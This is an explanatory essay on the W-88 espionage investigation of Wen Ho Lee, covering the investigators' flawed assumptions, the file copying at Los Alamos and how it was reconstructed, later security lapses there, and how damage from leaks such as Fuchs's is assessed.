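The U.S. House Select Committee's list of warheads also gives a reason to doubt that the source was one person at Los Alamos. The Los Angeles Times reported that Los Alamos had developed nearly all the weapons on the chart, which helped to explain the FBI's interest in the laboratory. But according to the committee, Los Alamos designed the W-76, W-78 and W-88, while Livermore designed the W-56, W-62 and W-87. Somebody who handled missiles for the armed forces could have found figures for all six in one place more easily than a designer at either laboratory, although China could also have combined several sources. The information about the five warheads besides the W-88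 might therefore have helped to narrow the search, but as of 3 January 1999 neither the Department of Energy nor the FBI had begun to investigate how China had obtained it.

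## Why did the W-88 investigation settle on one suspect?

By the end of May 1996, the FBI was investigating only Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and his wife Sylvia, a secretary there, even though the figures in the Chinese document could have come from any of thousands of copies. The fullest account of how this happened is the final report of the Attorney General's Review Team (2000), a Justice Department group led by federal prosecutor Randy Bellows. Known as the Bellows report, it draws on about 170 interviews and more than 42,000 pages of documents. Government censors removed many passages from the public version, including most of the names and the exact wording of some crucial findings.

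Every investigation of a leak rests on a *predicate*, a finding about what was lost, when and from where. The predicate in the W-88 case was already wrong when the FBI opened its full investigation, and nobody corrected it for more than three years.

### Nine bullets in September 1995

In July 1995 Notra Trulock's intelligence office at the Energy Department assembled a group of experts to check its analysts' suspicions about China. The group included intelligence analysts from several agencies and weapons designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratory that turned the W-88 design into a usable weapon. It appears in internal papers as the Kindred Spirit Analytical Group, after the code name of the case. The analysts from Trulock's office sat away from the table, and one participant described them as "tire kickers" and the designers as "voting members".

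After four meetings, the group produced a two-page list of nine bullet points, dated 8 September. According to *The Predicate*, members argued over individual words, but only two of the points drew dissent. The designers found that China had obtained some classified information about American weapons, which had probably shown its scientists what was achievable and helped them avoid dead ends. But they described the loss as limited and thought China might have made its advances on its own.

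The designers then went home to New Mexico and California, but their papers were too secret to leave Washington, where the analysts stayed. According to *The Predicate*, the analysts returned to their earlier view that China had obtained much more, and dismissed the designers' work as a list of possibilities that ignored probabilities. When Trulock's office briefed the FBI on 31 October, the agents believed they were hearing the experts' conclusions. But no weapons designer was present, and nobody gave the agents the bullet points, which the office had sent only to the CIA.

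The FBI therefore began with a stronger claim than the designers had made. Outsiders can't compare the two versions word for word because of the censorship, but the difference affects who the likely suspects are. A spy who handed over a warhead's design probably worked close to the designers, whereas a few measurements could have come from a contractor or a naval officer. The review team concludes that the FBI spent the years from 1996 to early 1999 investigating "the wrong crime".

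The analysts may have been sincere. One member of the group thought a leading analyst had no hidden agenda and had misremembered what the designers had agreed on. That would explain the briefing, but it doesn't explain why the office kept a two-page summary from the people who most needed it.

### The matrix and the missing records

The Energy Department began its own investigation, the Administrative Inquiry, on 25 September 1995. It assigned one investigator, and the FBI lent him an agent. They used *matrix analysis*, which *The Draft FISA Application*, by the Attorney General's Review Team, defines as comparing the known facts of a crime with the known facts about possible suspects. If a document leaked in Moscow on a certain day, for example, investigators find out who had read it and which of those people were in Moscow that day. With enough reliable facts, they may narrow the list to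 one suspect.

The method had a good record. Allan Kornblum, a Justice Department lawyer who handled surveillance requests, had seen it work in the cases of Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Earl Pitts of the FBI, who had both spied for Moscow. But it depends on knowing what leaked and on having records of who was where.

*Department of Energy, FBI, and Department of Justice Handling of the Espionage Investigation* (Thompson and Lieberman, 1999) describes the three lists that investigators wanted for Los Alamos. The two senators had led hearings on the case.

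| List | What the investigators could compile |
|---|---|
| People with access to the W-88 information | A list based on the wrong idea of what had leaked |
| People who had travelled to China in the relevant years | About 70 names, from patchy records |
| People who had met visiting Chinese scientists | No list, because the laboratory had not kept suitable records |

Even the first list of suspects was partly guesswork. An FBI agent who later worked on the case pointed out that the inquiry's report wrongly assumed that everyone with the right clearance in the right division had seen W-88 secrets.

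Outside the two design laboratories, the investigators had even less information. The Energy Department's system for tracking foreign travel did not exist in the 1980s, and no rule required its headquarters to keep such information permanently. The investigators found no usable travel or visitor records for Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. They never visited Pantex, although the October briefing had listed it as a place to check. The search could therefore produce suspects only at sites with good records, even if information had leaked from other sites.

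The inquiry dropped Livermore because of a misunderstanding. In April 1996 the department's investigator asked a scientist there about the laboratory's W-88 papers and came away with the date March 1990. This seemed to clear the whole laboratory, because the inquiry had dated the loss to between 1984 and 1988. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of the Bellows report, explains that the scientist thought he was answering a different question. Before visiting Livermore, the investigator had called the Lees "logical suspects" and warned that it was too early to draw conclusions. Two weeks after the visit, he called Wen Ho Lee the "most logical suspect".

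The two men were also anxious not to alert a spy, so they interviewed only three people in eight months, apart from the security officers who helped them. One of the three, at Los Alamos, told them that many people had access to a warhead's design during its development and that the documents would be voluminous. No known draft of their report mentions this. They didn't consult the designers who had written the nine bullets, even though those designers already knew about the suspected leak.

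### How the report changed on its way to the FBI

The FBI agent on loan never thought the inquiry would solve the case. In March 1996 he wrote a plan for the full investigation he expected to follow. He proposed first interviewing the experts formally, then finding out where the information had been available, when the Chinese had obtained it and who could have given it to them. He recommended further work at six places, including Sandia, Pantex and the Energy Department's headquarters. His supervisor called the proposal "a viable game plan", but the FBI then gave him another assignment.

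The department's investigator signed an 89-page report marked "Pending". It already favoured Wen Ho Lee as the culprit but warned that the team still had to review records at several other places. The version that reached the FBI on 28 May was 41 pages long, unsigned and marked "Closed". The intelligence office had removed the agent's plan and the warning about other places, and had added that the Lees "appear the most logical suspects". The agent's name was on the cover, though he had not seen the final text.

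Earlier drafts had named a third suspect, whom the office also removed without any new evidence. The review team suspects the office did this to make the case against the Lees look stronger. The third suspect later turned out to have declined the necessary clearance, and so never had the access that investigators had assumed. Removing the name was therefore correct, but only by luck, and the mistake casts doubt on the other names on the list.

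The final report still listed 32 people, 20 at Livermore and 12 at Los Alamos. Livermore was excluded, and the FBI opened its full investigation on only one of the 12 at Los Alamos, together with his wife.

### What a short list does to the odds

An invented example shows how much damage a wrong list can do. Suppose 2,000 people had access to the leaked information and one of them passed it to China. At first, investigators have no reason to suspect any one of them more than another. They then learn something about one man, perhaps a pattern of trips and contacts, that is 50 times more likely to be true of the culprit than of an innocent person.

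In the simplest version, the culprit is certain to show this pattern and one innocent person in 50 also shows it. Among 1,999 innocent people, about 40 will look just as suspicious. The man is therefore one of about 41 people who fit, and the chance that he is guilty is about 2 per cent. In general, if the evidence is L times likelier for the culprit and there are N people on the list, the chance is

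P = L / (L + N − 1).

If the investigators wrongly cut the list to 20, fewer than one of the other 19 would be expected to fit by chance, and the same formula gives 50/69, or about 72 per cent.

| People on the list | Innocent people expected to fit | Chance that the suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| 300 | 6 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 72% |

Nothing about the man himself has changed between the rows. The 72 per cent depends on the culprit being one of the 20. If the 20 are no likelier than anyone else to include him, the chance of that was only 1 per cent before the investigators looked at the evidence. (The middle row uses a figure from the real case. Will Lueckenhoff, a senior FBI agent who came to Albuquerque in 1998, thought there could easily be three hundred suspects, and called the inquiry's report "a piece of junk".)

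The factor of 50 can also be wrong. Investigators can only learn how unusual a pattern is by checking how many innocent people share it. If many scientists at a weapons laboratory had made similar trips and contacts, the factor might be 5 rather than 50. The chance of guilt would then fall to about 21 per cent, even on the list of 20.

### A name the FBI already knew

A handwritten note from 6 June 1995 in the Energy Department's files mentions "Lee", "wife" and a division at Los Alamos. That was a month before the expert group first met. People who worked on Chinese espionage already knew of Lee because he had been in touch with the suspect in the Livermore neutron bomb case.

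The FBI had investigated Lee over that contact from 1982 to 1984. He was deceptive when agents first asked about it, and he admitted passing unclassified information to a foreign government, according to Thompson and Lieberman. He took a polygraph test in January 1984, and the FBI closed the case in March. In 1982 a security official at Los Alamos had reviewed Lee's access to weapons computer programs and recommended, "we should get him out of there." But the FBI never formally told the Energy Department what it had learned, and the department might otherwise have withdrawn his clearance.

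An incident in February 1994 led the FBI to open a second, preliminary inquiry into Wen Ho Lee, which it closed while it waited for the Energy Department to finish a separate inquiry. Lee had also visited China's nuclear weapons design institute in 1986 and 1988. His wife, Sylvia, did no weapons work, but had taken it upon herself to regularly host Chinese delegations at Los Alamos.

All this justified investigating Lee, as the review team says repeatedly, but most of it concerned his general behaviour and did not connect him to the W-88. The inquiry's suggested motive, that he wanted to raise his standing with senior Chinese officials, was speculative and weak. The review team notes that it could apply to almost anyone who betrays one country to another.

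### Why didn't the FBI check?

The Energy Department told the FBI about its suspicions three times between July and October 1995. In July it invited the Bureau to join its assessment, but FBI headquarters declined to join until the department had enough evidence to support the charge on its face. A headquarters supervisor wanted a narrower review than the department planned, and wrote on the department's plan that "a warm gun barrel" would do for the time being.

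The FBI reasonably relied on weapons designers to judge whether China had American secrets, but it had much less reason to let the Energy Department choose the suspects, since finding spies was the FBI's own speciality. The department's investigator later complained that people had made far too much of his work, which he called "just a stupid Administrative Inquiry." Even he thought the FBI should have taken over in September 1995.

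The FBI opened its full investigation two days after receiving the report and did not ask its own agent, who had worked on the inquiry, what he thought of it. According to the review team's opening chapter, *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, the Albuquerque office gave the case to a single agent who also had other work. For much of the time the case was the lowest priority in the office's foreign intelligence programme, which was itself near the bottom of the office's priorities. When headquarters sent two more agents to help, Albuquerque put them on other assignments. For a substantial period the head of the office did not know what the investigation was based on.

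The office had few people, but the clues it missed were not obscure. In August 1995 the FBI's liaison agent for Los Alamos had reported to headquarters that experts disagreed about whether China needed outside help. In October he reported secondhand that the group had finished its assessment and had apparently found that it was possible, though not probable, that China had worked out the information without help, and that "a leak cannot be limited to any particular laboratory or organization". The Justice Department notes that the agent on the inquiry also named Livermore, Sandia, Pantex and the Energy Department's headquarters in a message to Albuquerque that December.

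On 17 May 1996 the designers repeated their cautious findings to the deputy energy secretary, Charles Curtis. Nobody from the FBI attended. Eleven days later the Energy Department sent the FBI the report on the Lees. In September the department gave the FBI a chronology that mentioned the nine bullets, but the FBI didn't ask for them.

The best remaining chance to catch the mistake came a year later, when the CIA assessed China's nuclear weapons programme for the White House. Its assessment described the Chinese document accurately, which should have shown the FBI that the Energy Department had misinformed it. But the CIA attached a summary that the FBI had supplied, which repeated the department's mistake. When the FBI received the assessment, it didn't notice that the appendix contradicted the main text. A reader outside the government could easily have mistaken the appendix for independent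 confirmation.

### The request for surveillance

In April 1997 Lee asked to bring in a Chinese national as a research assistant, and the FBI began preparing a request to put Lee under surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required an order from a special court, which had to find probable cause that Lee was an agent of a foreign power. Requests went first to a Justice Department office, where Kornblum was a deputy head. Kornblum was shocked by the apparent loss and had a colleague draft an application over the Independence Day holiday. After three drafts, the office told the FBI on 12 August that the evidence was insufficient.

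Kornblum's main objection was that the FBI had investigated only the Lees. Everyone else on the inquiry's short list also appeared to have had access to W-88 information and had travelled to China, so without investigating them the FBI could not show that the Lees stood out. The lawyers also thought the most suspicious incidents were too old, because the law required that the suspect currently "engages" in spying. Lee had also disclosed his visits to the Chinese design institute in his travel reports, though a spy might have left them out.

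The FBI took the unusual step of raising the refusal with the Attorney General, Janet Reno. She had Daniel Seikaly, a department official who had never handled such a request, review it. He spoke to Kornblum but apparently not to the FBI, and he agreed with the refusal.

The Attorney General's Review Team concludes that the lawyers should have sent the application to the court, given what they knew in 1997. Kornblum looked for suspicious activity within the previous six months, which is a poor test for spies who may be inactive for years. The team also argues that each remaining person becomes more likely to be guilty as investigators narrow the field from all Americans to people with clearances, then to those at Los Alamos, and finally to those who visited China at the right time. Larry Parkinson, the FBI's general counsel, asked why the Bureau could not seek surveillance of two or four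 people who fitted the criteria. Reno still thought the lawyers had been right, while the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, agreed with the review team.

The argument about the shrinking field of suspects holds only if each cut was justified, and the cut to Los Alamos was not. The review team knew this, and adds that the FBI's application repeated the Energy Department's false account of the loss, so nobody who knew the facts could have submitted it to any court. Kornblum did not know the account was false, but he had noticed a weakness that came partly from it, so his objection looks stronger in hindsight than the team's verdict on him suggests. However, the FBI had left out information about the 1994 incident that would have strengthened its request, and surveillance might have exposed the copying of weapons files that investigators found on Lee's computer in 1999.

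The FBI could still have corrected the investigation after the refusal, because the lawyers had told it to examine the other people on the list. Headquarters passed this instruction to the Albuquerque office, which did nothing. In December 1997 headquarters ordered preliminary inquiries into others named in the report. The Albuquerque office ignored the order, and headquarters did not insist until March 1999.

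Meanwhile Lee, the government's only suspect in the theft of a warhead design, still had access to secrets, including other warhead designs. The FBI had at first wanted him left in place so as not to alert him. In August 1997 Freeh told the Energy Department that the investigation was no longer a reason to keep him there, but the department did not move him until December 1998, and no one watched him in the meantime.

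### Was it ethnic profiling?

Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos, told reporters in 1999 that investigators had singled out Lee because he was Chinese American, and others made the same charge. The inquiry's first plan, of June 1995, seemed to support them. It proposed to begin by identifying "US citizens, of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design. It called this a logical starting point because American intelligence agencies believed that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese.

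The review team found no evidence of racial bias. It reports that the investigators never carried out that part of the plan and reviewed the files of everyone with the relevant access or travel, whatever their background. Of the 20 Livermore employees in the final report, nine were born in the United States and eight in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The team attributes the focus on Lee to his connection with the earlier Livermore suspect and to the preliminary inquiry that was already open. One Los Alamos official admitted that he was probably responsible for Lee's name coming up. The team calls this ironic, which suggests he was among those who later alleged bias, though the censors removed his name.

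This is good evidence that nobody sorted the files by ethnicity, but weaker evidence that ethnicity had no effect on how people judged what they found in them. Scientists who spoke Chinese or had relatives in China were more likely to travel there and have friends among Chinese visitors, so a matrix based on travel and friendships would probably have picked out Chinese Americans more often even if the investigators had no prejudice. The Lees' ethnicity also came up in August 1997, when Justice Department lawyers discussing the surveillance request remarked that two others on the list were ethnic Chinese too, which suggests that someone had treated ethnicity as relevant.

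### The search that began in 1999

On 7 March 1999 FBI agents interrogated Lee, hoping to leave him "in despair". They made threatening references to electrocution, which the Attorney General's Review Team calls inappropriate. He lost his job the next day. That month, agents visiting Sandia happened to speak to a member of the expert group and began to realise that they had misunderstood what China had obtained.

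The FBI then set up a task force to interview the group's original members and establish which information had leaked. The Energy Department's counterintelligence staff searched W-88 documents for it. The interviews and search turned up the widely circulated papers from the early 1980s that the experts had overlooked. The experts had also not realised in 1995 how many organisations shared the "interface documents" that contained some of the information.

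The agent on loan had recommended this work in March 1996. By the time the FBI began it, the case was in the newspapers, so any spy who was still active had been warned. Some of the documents were also more than fifteen years old. In May 2000 the review team would not predict whether the search would lead to a person. The government has not publicly identified the source of the W-88 information.

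## Why did computer records at Los Alamos reveal the file transfers only years later?

In March 1999, while the FBI was still looking for the source of the W-88 information, it found a different breach. By 1993, Wen Ho Lee had started copying a large collection of weapons files from the classified computers at Los Alamos to the unclassified ones, and then to portable tapes. The laboratory's computers had recorded most of this copying as it happened.

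### What Lee copied

Weapons designers simulate explosions with computer programs called *source codes*, which people can read and change. An *input deck* describes the materials and shape of a particular device, and other files supply the data the program needs. Someone with all three, and the skill to use them, can calculate how a weapon would behave. Stephen Younger, who headed the nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that the codes contained the results of a thousand American nuclear tests.

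Lee worked on such programs in X Division, the laboratory's weapons design division. The court papers use only letters to identify the ones he copied. According to the chapter on his computer in the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000), Codes B and I were for primaries, Code G was for secondaries and Code A could handle both. The deputy head of X Division testified that such a collection existed only at Los Alamos and Livermore, apart from Lee's private copy.

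In 1993 and 1994, according to the indictment, Lee bundled the files into 19 archives, moved them to the unclassified system and copied 17 of them onto nine tapes. In 1997 he copied six more files onto a tenth tape. Investigators recovered three of the ten tapes, but not the one from 1997. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) puts the size of the archives at more than 806 megabytes, slightly more than a compact disc holds. The report is Senator Arlen Specter's own work, and he acknowledged when he put it on the record that his subcommittee could not agree on one.

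### How the files left the classified system

Until January 1995, one storage system held both classified and unclassified files, in a "red" and a "green" partition. Scientists moved unclassified files from red to green through a computer called Machine C, which blocked any file marked as classified. But Machine C checked only the markings, and users could change those themselves. Lee removed the classified markings before transferring the files, so Machine C let them through.

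Lee went to a colleague in another part of the laboratory to make the tapes. Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000) reports FBI agent Robert Messemer's testimony that Lee asked the colleague to teach him to copy data to tape, saying he was preparing a résumé. The colleague left Lee a log-on name and password on a piece of paper. Prosecutors said Lee spent more than 40 hours on nights and weekends moving the files, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors Raise Stakes in Nuclear Secrets Case*.

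In January 1995 the laboratory physically separated the two halves of the storage system, which closed the route through Machine C. But in the mid-1990s the laboratory's computer managers installed a tape drive on Lee's classified computer. In 1997 he used it to copy a current design code directly to tape, although the FBI had been investigating him for espionage since May 1996.

### How examiners rebuilt the transfers

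The reconstruction began when investigators found, in a notebook from Lee's X Division office, a printed list of the files in a directory called "kf1" on the unclassified system. Specter's report for the Senate Judiciary Committee dates the discovery to 23 March 1999, two weeks after Lee lost his job. Los Alamos scientists who saw the list recognised the names of weapons codes.

Lee had already deleted the files when the scientists looked for them. He deleted them on six days in January and February, starting three days after the FBI interviewed him on 17 January. The scientists used the laboratory's backup tapes of its storage system to restore the directory as it had been before the deletions. They could then open the files and confirm what was in them.

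The history came from the storage system's logs, which recorded the user, file, date, time and command for each action. The logs listed all users' actions together in chronological order, so thousands of other people's entries could separate two of Lee's. Specialists had to pick out his entries and match them to the restored files. They took some months to put together the detailed spreadsheets that prosecutors used in court.

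The help desk recorded that on 22 January 1999 Lee asked why the files he had deleted were "not going away". The system kept deleted files for a while before overwriting them, and Messemer testified that the FBI came within days of losing the material.

The earliest logs dated from 1993, so they could not show whether Lee had copied anything before then. The logs also recorded only which account was used, so investigators needed a colleague to explain that Lee had done some of the work under the colleague's log-on.

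### The alert of August 1993

Computer staff at Los Alamos had built a program called NADIR, which Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, in *NADIR*, describe as a prototype meant to streamline and supplement the manual review of audit records. The program built a profile of each user's past behaviour and produced a report when the user departed from it, for example by working at unusual hours or transferring an unusual number of files.

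In August 1993, NADIR flagged Lee for moving a large number of files. The report went to the one investigator responsible for all such alerts, who did not contact Lee. Many scientists were moving files because the laboratory was preparing to split its storage system, and the investigator assumed this explained Lee's transfers. Nobody told the laboratory's counterintelligence office or the FBI.

The Energy Department later told Specter's subcommittee that NADIR flagged an average of 180 users a week. If each report took half an hour to check, one week's reports would take 90 hours. An investigator working alone would have had to dismiss most of them quickly, and a large file transfer would have been easy to dismiss in a year when such transfers were common.

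NADIR also looked for unusual rather than forbidden behaviour, so moving files from the classified to the unclassified side did not necessarily trigger a report. A narrower check might have worked better. The storage logs recorded changes of classification and moves between partitions, so a program could have listed every file that somebody relabelled as unclassified and then sent through Machine C. That list would probably have been shorter, and Lee's archives would have been on it.

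The NADIR records for 1994 are missing. Specter argues that the program must have kept flagging Lee that year, which is plausible given its design, but nobody can check. The Energy Department replied that Lee was not a suspect in 1993 or 1994. That was true in August 1993 but not after April 1994, when the FBI opened its preliminary inquiry, partly because of an allegation that he had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes.

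Specter's report suggests comparing the alerts with a list of people already under investigation. This would have missed Lee in August 1993, when there was no open case against him. But if the FBI had asked in April 1994 for past alerts, it would have found him, and he was still moving files more than a month later. The agents running the inquiry did not know about the alert, which had been seen by an investigator who was unaware of the inquiry.

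### The waiver in the binder

The FBI first tried to look at Lee's computer in November 1996. An agent from the Albuquerque office asked Terry Craig, who led the counterintelligence team at Los Alamos, whether employees had signed anything allowing the laboratory to review their messages. If Lee had agreed to monitoring, the FBI might not need a court order.

On 19 April 1995 Lee signed two "Rules of Use" forms, one for X Division's classified network and one for its unclassified network. By signing, he acknowledged that the laboratory monitored and recorded activity, and that using the network was "expressed consent" to this. X Division kept the forms in a binder.

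Craig did not find the 1995 forms and learned of them only in 1999. As Thompson and Lieberman explain, he knew of a new training programme that would require employees to accept monitoring, and he correctly told the agent that Lee had not yet completed it. He also told the agent that X Division's computers showed no *banner*, a log-in notice that warns users about monitoring. He based this on his experience elsewhere in the laboratory and had not asked anyone in X Division, where a banner appeared at every log-in.

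The Attorney General's Review Team blames the FBI at least as much, because its agents avoided the people who knew the computers best for fear of alerting Lee. Craig had also given the agent the laboratory's computer guidelines, which stated that the laboratory or the federal government could audit any user's computer without notice and pass the findings to law enforcement. The agent promised to send the guidelines to headquarters, but he "got distracted" and they stayed in a file in Albuquerque. A supervisor in Washington noticed that they had not arrived and wrote "So where is it?" in the margin of a message, but did not ask for them.

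Lee accepted the new monitoring terms some time before May 1997. The FBI had known since November that he would have to accept them, but it did not check whether he had.

### Searching or monitoring?

Some of the trouble came from confusing a search, which examines existing files, with monitoring, which follows what somebody does from then on, such as by reading e-mails as they arrive. The agent asked FBI headquarters about searching Lee's computer but asked Craig for paperwork about reviewing e-mail. Craig then demonstrated that no banner appeared when he opened the e-mail program, but this provided little information about the stored files.

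The agent who later ran the case thought that e-mail monitoring would not have revealed any of the copying either. In 1996, the evidence was already in Lee's directories and in the logs.

The FBI's legal advice reached agents in Albuquerque without its exceptions. Marion Bowman, a senior FBI national security lawyer, remembered saying that agents would need a court order unless there was a banner or Lee had signed a waiver. The lawyer who had consulted him remembered only the exception for banners. The supervisor who passed the advice to Albuquerque mentioned neither exception, so the agents there read that they needed an order from the surveillance court. When they objected a week later that the laboratory told its staff that e-mail was not private, the supervisor replied that the judge would never accept a lower standard.

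The FBI then left Lee's office computer out of the surveillance request it prepared in 1997. In May of that year, less than a month after Lee made his tenth tape, agents discussed whether he knew enough to copy information from a mainframe to a disk. In 1998 a new agent with experience of computer crime doubted that a court order was necessary, but she got the same answer about banners. As late as 22 February 1999, someone at the laboratory told the FBI that there was no banner. The FBI got access on 5 March, when it asked Lee for permission and he agreed.

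Thompson and Lieberman consider it unclear whether the 1995 forms would have permitted the search the FBI wanted. The review team has no doubt that they would have, and a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime section told the team that he would have advised the FBI to take everything.

The FBI could have avoided the argument by using the logs, which showed which files Lee had moved and when, but not what was in them, much as a telephone company's records show which numbers a customer dialled. The laboratory had already given the FBI its records of who entered and left X Division. The laboratory's specialists estimated that in 1996 they would have needed between a week and two months to list the files Lee had used. The file names alone would have alarmed a weapons designer, and the FBI could have taken the list to the surveillance court. It might then have stopped Lee from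 making the tenth tape.

The door records mattered even more once the laboratory barred Lee from X Division on 23 December 1998, following a polygraph test, but still nobody read them. He tried to get back in that evening and again at 3:31 the next morning. By 10 February he had tried almost twenty times. According to Specter's report, Lee later told investigators that the missing tapes had been in his office on 23 December and that he had destroyed them. The FBI says it learned of the attempted entries only on 13 March 2000, when he had been in jail for three months.

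### How secret were the files, and who else got them?

The indictment described the files as Secret and Confidential Restricted Data, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the information was "not classified at the time". The laboratory had handled the files as "Protect as Restricted Data", a category for computer material that it kept on the classified system without reviewing every item. Officials assigned the formal classification levels after they discovered the copying.

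Both descriptions can be correct. American law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons because of its content, even if nobody has marked it as classified. The missing labels were therefore more relevant to what Lee knew and intended than to the damage the files could do. He could argue that nobody had told him the files were secret, and prosecutors could answer that he had removed the markings that kept them on the classified side.

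Experts also disagreed about how much the files were worth. Younger testified that they could "change the global strategic balance" if they fell into the wrong hands and someone there knew how to use them. John Richter, a veteran Los Alamos weapons designer, testified for the defence that nearly all the information was already public. The two men were partly talking about different things, because a designer might find most of the physics in a library and still need years to turn it into a working program.

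The government never showed that any of the files had reached a foreign state, and the computer records can't establish whether any did. Lee denied spying and said he had made the tapes as backups. In 1998 he connected to the unclassified system from Taiwan, opened one of the archives and copied two unclassified files from it. The FBI could not tell from the available logs whether he, or anyone using his password, had copied classified files the same way. For more than four years, anyone with his employee number and password could have reached the archives over the internet. Once the data was on a portable tape, someone could have copied it on another machine without leaving a trace in the laboratory's logs.

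Lee spent 278 days in jail before he pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts and promised to explain what had happened to the tapes. The judge apologised to him for the conditions in which the government had held him.

### Three later alarms at Los Alamos

The laboratory had three more well-known scares over the next few years, and in each of them its records failed in a different way.

| Episode | What the laboratory's records showed | How the problem came to light |
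|---|---|---|
| Hard drives, 2000 | Nothing about who had taken them | Staff checked a vault during a wildfire |
| Disks, 2004 | Two disks that had never existed | Staff carried out an inventory |
| Documents at a worker's home, 2006 | Nothing that raised an alarm | Police answered a call |

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached, staff found that two hard drives were missing from a vault in X Division. The drives held information for the emergency teams that would disarm a stolen or improvised nuclear device. The laboratory waited about three weeks before telling the Energy Department. The drives were still missing on 14 June, when Congress held the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Security Failures at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2000). Two days later they turned up behind a photocopier, in an area investigators had already searched. People with access to the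 vault did not have to sign for the drives, so investigators had no log and had to question everybody who could have taken them. The government charged no one.

In July 2004, laboratory staff did check an inventory, and it listed two classified disks that nobody could find. The director quickly stopped nearly all work at Los Alamos, and some of it did not resume for months. In January 2005, the Energy Department announced that the disks had never existed. Staff had created bar codes for more disks than they used, and the spare codes had stayed on the inventory. Checking whether anyone had ever used the two disks might have prevented much of the disruption.

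In October 2006, police in Los Alamos answered a report of a disturbance at a mobile home. They found evidence of drugs, as well as memory sticks and papers with classified information from the laboratory. A contract worker who lived there had been scanning old documents and had taken some home. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and investigators found no sign that she had passed anything to a foreign government. She could plug a memory stick into a classified computer because nobody had blocked the port. The laboratory did not know the documents were gone until the police told it.

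## How do investigators work out what was lost?

Once officials learn that secrets have leaked, they want to know how much harm the leak did, even if they never find the person responsible. A *damage assessment* is an official estimate of what the victim lost and what the other side gained. In principle, it has four steps.

| Step | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| List what the source could reach | A known source and good records of access | Nobody knows who the source was, or he saw papers outside his own job |
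| Establish what he probably passed | A confession, or papers from the other side | The spy lies or forgets, or a courier garbles the material |
| Compare it with what the recipient built | Knowledge of the recipient's weapons | Similar designs can have different origins |
| Estimate the time or tests saved | A judgement of what the recipient would have done alone | Nobody can observe what did not happen |

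Assessors could attempt all four steps for Klaus Fuchs, who confessed and whose reports later turned up in Soviet papers. In the W-88 case, they could not complete even the first step because they had not identified the source of the leak.

### What Fuchs could reach and what he passed

The fullest public assessment from the time is *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), compiled by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. About 200,000 people worked on the wartime project, but the staff thought only a few hundred could have given Moscow broad and important information. Fuchs was one of three Britons with complete access to the gaseous diffusion work at Columbia University in New York. At Los Alamos, according to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the British mission could see every report. The main gap in Fuchs's knowledge was plutonium production.

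The Americans had two accounts of what Fuchs passed, his confession and an interview in which Michael Perrin, a British atomic energy official, took him through the technical details. Both depended on his word. The committee's staff gave several reasons to doubt these accounts when they explained why the two documents were still secret. Soviet agents might have garbled some of the material, or Fuchs might have mistakenly thought he had handed over certain things. He might even have "overconfessed", claiming to have betrayed secrets he had kept, in the hope that a newspaper would print them and Moscow would read them.

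FBI agents questioned Fuchs in London from 20 May to 2 June 1950, and he repeated essentially the same story with some additions. His account was consistent, but the agents could not tell from it what had reached Moscow.

Soviet behaviour provided some independent evidence. A Soviet official asked David Greenglass for a formula for the explosive lenses in the Nagasaki bomb, but Greenglass did not know enough science to supply one. When Harry Gold later offered to visit Greenglass again on a trip to see Fuchs, his Soviet superior said it was not worth the trouble. The staff reasonably inferred that Moscow valued Fuchs more than Greenglass. But behaviour is easy to misread. When President Truman told Stalin about the new bomb in July 1945, Stalin showed so little interest that the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, concluded that Stalin had not grasped its importance.

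### One year, eighteen months or ten years

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that four men had together advanced the Soviet programme by "18 months as a minimum". They were Fuchs, Greenglass, Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, each thought that Fuchs alone might have saved Moscow about a year. William Laurence, a science writer for the New York Times, put the saving at three years or more, and possibly ten.

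The staff reached their figure by asking how much the same information would have helped the Americans. They argued that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, its own project would have been at least eighteen months further along. But the Soviets knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they began. On the other hand, the Soviets had less uranium and a country to rebuild.

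The staff argued more convincingly that espionage was valuable for avoiding mistakes. The Americans had built three plants to enrich uranium by three different methods, and after the war they used gaseous diffusion almost exclusively. Anyone who knew this could save the cost of the other two. However, the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so what Fuchs revealed about gaseous diffusion can't have brought forward the test of August 1949. It was more useful for building up a stockpile afterwards. Estimates of the damage therefore depend on whether investigators consider the date of the first bomb or the number of bombs some years later.

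The committee could also consider only the spies it knew about. Theodore Hall was not among the four it covered, although the FBI questioned him that same year. Much of what he gave Moscow probably overlapped with Fuchs's reports, but the overlap was useful because Soviet scientists could check one source against the other.

### What the Soviet papers added

Russian scholars began to publish Soviet intelligence papers on the bomb in 1992. They include reviews of the stolen material by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project. In March 1943 he wrote that the material was of enormous value and would let his scientists skip many laborious stages of the work. His scientists still used some of the time this saved to repeat many of the measurements, partly because Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who ran the project after the war, feared that the West had planted false data.

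Historians mostly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union between one and three years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the West. Estimates differ largely because historians disagree about what was delaying the project.

A country can work on a bomb's design and produce the nuclear material for it at the same time. If the design takes D years and the material takes M years, the bomb will be ready after roughly the longer of the two:

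T = max(D, M).

Suppose a stolen design cuts D from five years to three. The time saved then depends on the material, as these invented figures show.

| Years to produce the material | Bomb ready without the theft | Bomb ready with the theft | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

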